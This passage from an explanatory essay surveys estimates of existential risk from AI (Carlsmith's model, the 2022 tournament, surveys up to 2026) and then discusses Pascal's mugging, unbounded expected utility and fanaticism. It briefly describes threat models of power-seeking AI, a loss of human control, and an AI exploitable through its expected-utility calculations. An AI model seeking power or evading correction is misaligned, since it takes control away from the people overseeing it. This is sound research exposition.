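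Critics say this method makes the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, named the problem the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%, but ten steps at 80% give 11%, so being slightly too cautious about every step makes the final estimate far too low. Each step's probability also assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to imagine fully. By Carlsmith's fifth step, the world has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems that seek power, after whatever warnings came first. A forecaster who instead pictures today's world, with its present defences and habits, will give the step too low a probability.

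The hesitation can just as easily exaggerate the danger. If someone lists ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each one 90%, the estimated chance of survival is 35%. The direction of the error depends on whether the forecaster has split catastrophe or survival into steps.

Carlsmith acknowledges these biases but points out that some events do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can easily forget this. As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He admits this check is weak because he already had the longer version in mind. He also worried that detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed, and that most of the people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it.

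The conclusion could also be true even if some premises are false, for instance if a catastrophe came from simpler systems than the ones Carlsmith describes. His 5% is therefore a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for other ways AI might seek power. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to seize control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about estimates that consider only sudden disasters. These estimates omit a gradual, permanent loss of human control, which is correct only if such a loss has zero probability, and regularity forbids a credence of zero.

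A formula can include more than one route. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. Humanity then does well only if the AI is both well aligned (it has the goals people want it to have) and corrigible (it lets people correct it). With p₃ for failure on one of these counts and p₄ for failure on the other after passing the first,

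p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If p₁ and p₂ are each 50% and p₃ and p₄ are each 20%, the first route alone gives 5% and both together give 9%.

### The tournament of 2022

A different approach is to ask many people and reward the accurate ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters wait a long time to learn how accurate they were and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Later that year, Karger and Tetlock helped organise a tournament that tried to deal with the problem.

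The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. It had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. Participants made forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then worked in teams, where they could argue and revise. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Because the organisers could not reward correct forecasts of extinction, they rewarded participants on the long-run questions for accurately predicting what others would say. They hoped each forecaster would expect the others to think hard and get close to the truth, and would therefore do the same.

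The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause. Estimates differed more within each group than between the two groups. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate was about a hundred billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

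Months of argument did little to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were patiently sifting evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions so distant that no result would embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

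The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed partly about how powerful AI would become. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that transformative or human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% on that survey to 1%. Doubt about fast progress was therefore only part of their disagreement with the experts. Many superforecasters also thought that people would probably survive the arrival of such systems.

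### Percentages and "1 in X"

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that the wording of a question could matter far more than any of these disagreements. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both close to the experts' figures.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. They then asked people to estimate the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

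For AI, the answer had fallen by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which change moved the answers. Someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% on a form that asks for percentages, because 1% looks small. After reading about lightning and presidents, the same person has much smaller numbers to choose from. But the lower figure isn't necessarily the true one, because listing several very rare events can push answers down, just as asking for percentages can keep them up. Most of these respondents probably had no settled credence to measure.

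The organisers didn't run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on them, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect, such as a thousandfold drop, would take the experts' 3% to 3 in 100,000. The tournament's background material had also given participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

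### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts), superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

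Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer 3% over 0.38% or the reverse.

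The errors about AI progress count against the slow timelines behind some of the low estimates. But when the superforecasters assumed advanced AI by 2070, their estimate of the risk rose only to about 1%. Justifying the experts' higher figure would also require showing that the superforecasters were wrong about what happens after such AI arrives, which none of the 38 questions tested.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, a group that tests AI systems, had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

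### Estimates from 2026

The panel's June 2026 forecasts are the most detailed recent ones. The median expert gave a 2% chance under slow AI progress, and 10% under rapid progress, that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts expected most of the risk to come after 2030. With rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. In that scenario, the median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

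These figures include disasters from which the other nine-tenths of humanity might recover, and they leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so they don't measure existential risk. Other surveys define "catastrophe" much more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% under business as usual. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost.

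The table sets the main surveys side by side. Their questions differ, so the medians are only roughly comparable.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
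| Expert panel, June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The leaders' figure comes from 59 people who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for prominent people in the field, and agreed to share their answers. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it and rarely get invited to such a meeting, so the survey was very unlikely to produce a low median. The organisers acknowledged this bias. The wording matters here too, since one respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad future at all.

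Self-selection can raise the figure even further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question that the AI researchers had answered. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band. In the 2023 survey of researchers, a minority gave very high answers, which pulled the mean up to 16.2%, more than three times the median. A writer can therefore make the field look calm or alarmed by choosing which average to quote.

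AI models now give estimates as well. In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models have learned from much the same texts, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their close agreement is therefore not strong evidence, and the 10% probably reflects human opinion. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, which could mean that more capable models give higher estimates of the risk, though price is a rough guide to ability.

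### Should governments use these numbers?

Estimates like these circulated mainly among specialists until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that lawmakers and investors began asking why anyone was building a technology that its own makers gave a 10% or 20% chance of causing catastrophe.

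Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not act on such numbers. They ask how a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate risk from records of past accidents, but nothing like human extinction through AI has happened before. Astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large asteroids strike, because the process is purely physical, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and governments' responses to it. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and those in the tournament gave written reasons that drew on no special evidence or models that would make an expert's hunch better than anyone else's.

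They argue that a good track record on other questions wouldn't help, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. A cautious forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports one below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet on an ordinary mix of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse than a forecaster who reports the true probabilities under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Scoring rules can even encourage overestimates. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does best to lean towards the high end of her range.

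Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to estimate the risk from comparisons with past events. The starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the comparison. That range supports the complaint that the choice of comparison determines the answer. It also shows that estimates can be well above the tiny probabilities in philosophers' examples without relying on anyone's hunch about AI.

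The objection is partly about political legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting as research or to its use by private decision-makers. They think governments should choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor claim in the essay that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is a confident judgement about probabilities they say nobody can estimate.

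The usual reply to the objection is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch in 1986 and also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities because there are no others.

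The arithmetic shows how a decision can imply a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost $80 billion and halve the probability p that AI kills all eight billion people, and a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life. The rule is worth its cost if

(p / 2) × 8 × 10⁹ × $10⁶ > $8 × 10¹⁰

which holds whenever p is above 1 in 50,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has ever written down an estimate. (The halving is also a guess, and often a harder one to make than p.)

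This reply doesn't make the published estimates more reliable. A government might also reject the rule for reasons other than cost, for instance because it can't justify the restriction to the people who would bear it. But officials who weigh costs need only decide whether the risk is above or below 1 in 50,000, which is easier than choosing between 0.38% and 3%. All the medians in the table and the lowest of Freitas Groff's figures are far above that threshold. The college graduates' estimates were above it when they answered in percentages and far below it when they answered "1 in X". An official whose credence shifts that much with the wording might do better to represent it as a range.

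## How non-zero credences and unlimited stakes produce paradox

A government can do ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a credence of 5%, or even one in 50,000. But regularity also requires some credence in claims that hardly anyone takes seriously, such as a stranger's claim to have magic powers. If value is unbounded, someone can always describe a prize large enough for such a claim to dominate the calculation.

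### The mugger without a gun

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number too large to write out. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies a religious life.

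*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise and works through the arithmetic. The victim is Pascal, who maximises expected utility and considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger offers to bring him 100 livres tomorrow in exchange for his wallet, which holds 10. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance, which makes the promise worth a tenth of a livre. The mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres. At the same odds that would be worth 20 livres, but Pascal now thinks the odds are much worse, because he doubts that the man has so much money.

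The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's credence that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10¹⁶ days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

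Pascal hands over the wallet. If the wallet is worth c and his credence that the mugger will keep the promise is p, he should accept any promise worth more than c / p. A lower credence only means that the mugger has to promise more. Pascal could refuse every promise only if his credence were exactly zero, which regularity rules out.

Pascal rejected the 20,000-livre offer by lowering his credence as the promise grew. He can't do that the second time, because he has already given one credence that applies to a promise of any size. He could still argue that a larger promise is stronger evidence of lying, but this evidence would have to strengthen at least as fast as the promises grow.

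Another reply is that the stranger might do the opposite of what he says, so the good and bad possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly. One commenter on his post pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance. If paying makes the deaths less likely by even one part in 10¹⁰⁰, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still far larger than anything else in the calculation.

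The problem can arise without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, observe that a random person in a stadium crowd also has some chance of being a magician who richly rewards gifts of wallets. The same arithmetic implies that you should offer this person your wallet, then do the same with someone else. But the person might instead repay you with many days of misery, and once all such possibilities have some probability, it is hard to see what they add up to.

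### Prizes that grow faster than credences shrink

Favoring simple hypotheses over complicated ones does not prevent the paradox. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of this preference, treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of L bits a prior (its weight before any evidence) of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the prior. A world with a magician from outside the Matrix takes a long program to describe, so its prior is tiny. But the number of people the magician can kill affects the prior only through the length of that number's description, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

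Yudkowsky uses a notation in which each additional arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes

His mugger's number has four arrows, but 3↑↑4, a tower of four threes, is enough to show the problem. It equals 3 raised to the power of about 7.6 trillion and has about 3.6 trillion digits. Suppose the magician hypothesis takes a billion bits to describe. Its prior is then about 1 divided by a number with 301 million digits. Multiplying that prior by 3↑↑4 victims still gives an expected number of victims with more than 3 trillion digits. Changing the claim from 3↑↑3 victims to 3↑↑4 might add ten bits to the description, which divides the prior by about a thousand, while the number of victims grows from 13 digits to 3.6 trillion digits.

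Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that ran on some practical version of this method. A person would dismiss the mugger, whether or not she could explain why, but a program that only multiplies probabilities by utilities can't do that. Even a threat that a philosopher made as a joke could outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculations. He considered a prior that penalises hypotheses for the time and memory needed to compute them, but doubted that it was true because it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

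### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a version of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that the trouble goes beyond paying muggers. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), an agent faces an environment that works like an unknown machine. She enters a whole number, and it returns another. She has tried a finite number of inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its expected utility is a sum over all her hypotheses f about the machine:

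EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

The theorem has three conditions.

1. Her hypotheses include every computable function (one that a computer program could calculate) that fits the results so far, and each has a probability above zero.
2. Some program can calculate a floor for those probabilities. Given the description of any such function, it returns a positive number no greater than the function's probability.
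3. Her utilities are unlimited in size, and they are always at least as large, ignoring plus and minus signs, as some computable function that is also unlimited.

Under these conditions, the sum does not converge for any untried input. A simplicity prior meets the second condition, because a program can measure the length of a description.

The proof uses a sequence, B(n), that exceeds any computable function infinitely often. B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs, in a list of all possible programs, returns for the input k. For each program that returns a number, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and then, for the new input, gives a result whose utility is at least that number in size. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable floor, so 1 divided by the floor is also computable, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Whenever this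 happens, a hypothesis with probability p has a utility U of at least 1/p in size, so p × U is at least 1 in size. Expected utility is the sum of these products, and it does not converge because infinitely many of them are at least that large.

Bounded utilities always give convergent sums, so a computable utility function has well-defined expectations under such a prior if and only if it is bounded. The second condition also shows how hard it is to solve the problem by penalising large claims. A prior that did so would have to either give some computable hypotheses zero probability or assign probabilities that fall below every positive lower bound a program could compute.

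*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that choose a policy for a sequence of actions and get a perception after each one. Suppose that a program, given any level of utility, can find a series of perceptions that guarantees more than that level. Then every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee less than any given level, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Maximizing expected utility therefore gives these agents no recommendation, unlike Pascal in Bostrom's example.

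The 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc considers perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. A donor who wants children to live, rather than to receive reports that they are alive, doesn't have such a utility function, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. But her expected utility isn't guaranteed to be finite either. De Blanc lists two other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute. He thinks the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

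### Two games with a coin

Expected values can also be infinite or undefined in games that need only a coin. In the St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, uses the same tosses but pays the player 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and charges her 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even.

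| First heads on toss | Probability | St. Petersburg prize | Adds to expectation | Pasadena payoff | Adds to expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 | ±2ⁿ/n | ±1/n |

Each row of the St. Petersburg game adds $1 to its expected value, so the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, grows without limit. A player who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite sum for one game, although she has a three-quarters chance of winning $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that this looks like a counterexample to maximising expected value, though it is not a formal contradiction. An earlier version of the entry quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's guess that "few of us would pay even $25" to play.

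No real casino could pay the largest prizes. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars (just over a billion), the game is worth only $31. Money also matters less to a player the more she has. But neither point removes the paradox if utility is unbounded, because the prizes can then be things whose utilities double at each step. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. He compares this game with one in which every prize is one life smaller. The first game turns out better however the coin lands, but both games have infinite expected value, so expected value cannot rank the first one higher.

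The Pasadena game doesn't even have an infinite expectation. In the order of the table, its terms are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which approaches about 0.69. If someone instead takes one positive term and then four negative ones, over and over, the same terms add up to 0. Other orders give a million, minus a million or any other total. The rules of the game give no reason to add up the rows in one order rather than another, so it has no expected value at all.

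Easwaran has proposed using a "weak expectation" instead. A game has one if, for any large enough number of plays, a player's average payoff is very likely to be close to some fixed number. For the Pasadena game, that number is about 0.69. Alexander (2011) objects in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that the weak expectation of a modified version of the game may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Some games have no weak expectation either. In the Agnesi game, which Wilkinson discusses, the payoff can be any number v, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). This density is symmetric around zero, but the average payoff of a million plays is spread out exactly as widely as the payoff of one.

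### How one strange game contaminates every choice

Nobody has to play these games for them to cause trouble. Suppose an option gives a probability p of a Pasadena game and otherwise yields some ordinary amount x. Its expectation is

(1 − p)x + p(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

Even if p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes every term in the series extremely small, rearranging the terms can still produce any total, so the whole option has no expected value. Wilkinson credits this point to Hájek and Michael Smithson, among others. If a donor gives any credence to someone running such a game in the future, whatever she does now, then the vitamin A supplements, the AI research and burning the money all have undefined expected values. This is the strictest form of paralysis, because an undefined quantity is not greater than, less than or equal to anything, so she can't even call the options equally good.

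One way to avoid this problem is to compare options by their differences. If the game would be equally likely and turn out the same way whatever the donor chooses, the gifts differ only in how many children they save, so a gift that saves one more child is better. But if one gift makes the game more likely by even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference in value between them includes a Pasadena series. Work to prevent extinction probably has such an effect, because the game can take place only if someone survives.

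Wilkinson gives reasons to doubt that a rational person must give the game any credence. That person may know that the game would violate a law of nature. Also, a requirement to give every possible outcome some credence does not imply a requirement to give some credence to every possible way of distributing probability over outcomes. For example, someone could give a 3/4ⁿ chance of 2ⁿ future lives for every whole number n ≥ 1. She rules out none of these totals, but her expectation is only 3 lives, because her credences fall faster than the totals rise. Regularity for amounts of value is therefore compatible with well-behaved expectations. Expectations break down once she gives some credence to a process whose large payoffs are too probable, and regularity for all contingent propositions would require this, because "someone will run a Pasadena game" is a contingent proposition.

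This is why Wilkinson relies more on his model of civilisations spreading into isolated clusters, which doesn't require anyone to play a Pasadena game. He thinks being certain that humanity won't survive into the distant future is far more overconfident than being certain that nobody will ever play one.

### Infinite prizes

With an infinite prize, the trouble takes a single multiplication. In modern versions of Pascal's Wager, salvation has infinite utility and everything else is finite. If the probability that God exists is p and the utility of a religious life without God is f, then wagering for God has an expected utility of

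p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

for every p above zero. But a person could also toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss is just as good. So is buying one ticket in a million-ticket lottery and wagering only if it wins. Hájek argues that the same may be true of anything a person does, since any action could leave some chance that she ends up wagering. A rule that was supposed to settle the most important choice in life then ranks having breakfast equal to choosing God. Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis starts from a universe that may contain infinitely many people, but here a small chance of one infinite prize is enough.

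Hájek and Jackson discuss replacing ∞ with infinite quantities that do shrink when multiplied by a fraction. A 0.9 chance of salvation and a 0.1 chance are then no longer equal in value, and the 0.9 chance is better, as it should be. But the gap in value between any two different chances is still infinite, even if they differ by only 10⁻²⁰. Any increase in the probability of salvation would therefore outweigh every finite good.

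The standard axioms of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities, but the problem also arises with finite ones. Only finitely many people will ever read Pascal's argument, so among those who give God a non-zero credence, some reader has the lowest. A large enough finite prize would persuade even that reader. Bostrom's mugger also relies on a finite prize, assuring Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite".

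### What fanaticism is

Philosophers define fanaticism using only finite goods. Russell formulates it as the claim that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. A matching negative claim is that for any finite loss x and any such p, there is a finite loss y so bad that it is better to suffer x for sure than to risk y with probability p. Neither claim implies that any particular good or loss in the real world is large enough.

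Expected value with no limit on value implies fanaticism, because a chance p of any y larger than x/p beats getting x for sure. Risk-averse attitudes can imply it too. If a donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, she prefers a one-in-a-million chance to saving one person for sure once the prize passes 10¹² lives. If she maximized expected lives saved, the threshold would be a million. If her utility grows with the logarithm of the number, the prize must be far larger, but some finite number is still enough. Russell divides fanaticism into a claim about how good things can be and a claim about how to weigh risks. Someone can reject it by denying either that anything is good enough to justify the gamble or that a tiny chance of something extremely good counts in proportion to its size.

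People often use "fanaticism" or "Pascal's mugging" for any concern about an unlikely disaster. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) calls this a "bastardized version" of the mugging. Russell describes Kayla, who skips her mother's birthday because her cough, though probably an allergy, might be COVID-19, which could kill her grandfather. Nobody would call her a fanatic. A donor may prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people to saving one person for sure, yet refuse every gamble with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success. The donor isn't a fanatic either, because fanaticism is a claim about all probabilities, however small.

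Fanatics don't necessarily give in to muggers, either. A fanatic whose credence in a promise of N happy days is 1/N² expects only 1/N of a day from it, so the more the mugger promises, the less she expects. Someone who thinks that no outcome can be better than 10²⁰ happy days is not a fanatic, but at Pascal's credence she would still hand over her wallet for a promise of 10¹⁸.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, separates the two differently, with two cases. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for the same change, the warlord will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and pay the warlord, even if both offers had the same expected value. Snow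 in Los Angeles is very unlikely but, unlike the spell, it fits our understanding of how the world works.

His first proposal is that people may ignore possibilities that are far enough from their best model of the world. This fails when they are unsure which model is right. Suppose two theories of physics each get a credence of 49% and a third gets 2%. Each of the first two predicts an event that is very distant according to the other theories, while the third theory's event is only moderately distant according to the first two. The third event can then be the closest on average, and a person who ignores the other two events would treat it as certain even though it has only a 2% chance.

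Kaczmarek therefore allows people to ignore a possibility only if it occurs solely in models that together get a tiny share of their credence. This excuses them from paying the man with the spell but not from considering the warlord's offer. The warlord might still be lying, so the rule doesn't protect people from ordinary fraud. It does block the tactic of making the lie bigger, because a mugger who keeps raising the prize must eventually promise something that conflicts with everything his victim believes about the world. Someone still has to decide how small a share of credence counts as tiny. The rule also permits people to ignore the spell but doesn't require them to, so a fanatic may still pay for it.

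### Which premise to drop

The mugging and the undefined expectations depend on four premises, although not every case needs all of them.

1. Every contingent possibility gets a credence above zero.
2. Credences in large claims do not fall fast enough to offset the size of the claims.
3. Utility has no ceiling or floor.
4. The right choice is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated from a single number for each credence and counting every possible outcome.

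Dropping the first premise would defeat the mugger, but a person who did so could never learn that a claim she had ruled out was true. The main remedies reject or change one of the other three. Using priors that penalise large claims means rejecting the second, and bounding utility means rejecting the third. The other remedies change the fourth. Small-probability discounting leaves some outcomes out of the calculation even though their credence is above zero, and imprecise credences replace single numbers with ranges. Wilkinson's stronger version of expected value theory adds a way to rank options that have no expected value.

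## Must a tiny probability of a vast good outweigh a sure one?

People look for such remedies because they think it is a mistake to choose a long shot over a safe bet merely because the prize is big enough. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, illustrates this intuition with a choice between two options. One guarantees hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness for all life on Earth. The other gives a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better, and otherwise everyone dies at once. A fanatic must hold that the gamble is the right choice if the better outcome is good enough.

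Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, doubts that such feelings are reliable, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors convicted as readily when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If intuition fails at 1%, there is little reason to trust it at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson instead asks what a person has to accept to avoid fanaticism.

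### Fifty thousand good deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade. He then offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

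| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | just under 1 in 1,000 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | just under 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

The chance after n trades is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below one in a million at n = 13,809, since ln(10⁶) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 13,808.6. By then, the person has exchanged a sure year for that chance through trades that each looked favorable. After 50,000 trades, the person predictably dies that night.

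Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good prospects are must have at least one of three properties.

- **Reckless:** a large enough finite prize, however unlikely, can outweigh any sure payoff. This is almost exactly what other philosophers call fanaticism.
- **Timid:** however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop for which no increase in the payoff, however large, would compensate.
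- **Non-transitive:** some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can make up for each slight drop in probability, and a finite number of these drops will bring the probability as low as anyone likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. The argument doesn't depend on the figures 0.999 and 10, because the devil only needs some series of trades that each look worthwhile. It also works with years of suffering, where each trade makes the suffering much shorter but slightly more likely.

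Wilkinson uses much the same argument but admits that a reader might find it easier to reject one of the trades than to accept the conclusion. At some point in the series, she would turn down a vastly longer life to avoid an extra 0.1% risk. That seems odd, but perhaps less odd than taking the final ticket. In his other arguments, he tries to show that refusing has worse implications than this.

### Bigger stakes, same odds

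Suppose a donor would rather save 1,000 people for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, however large. Wilkinson then asks what the donor would do if the certain option saved only one person.

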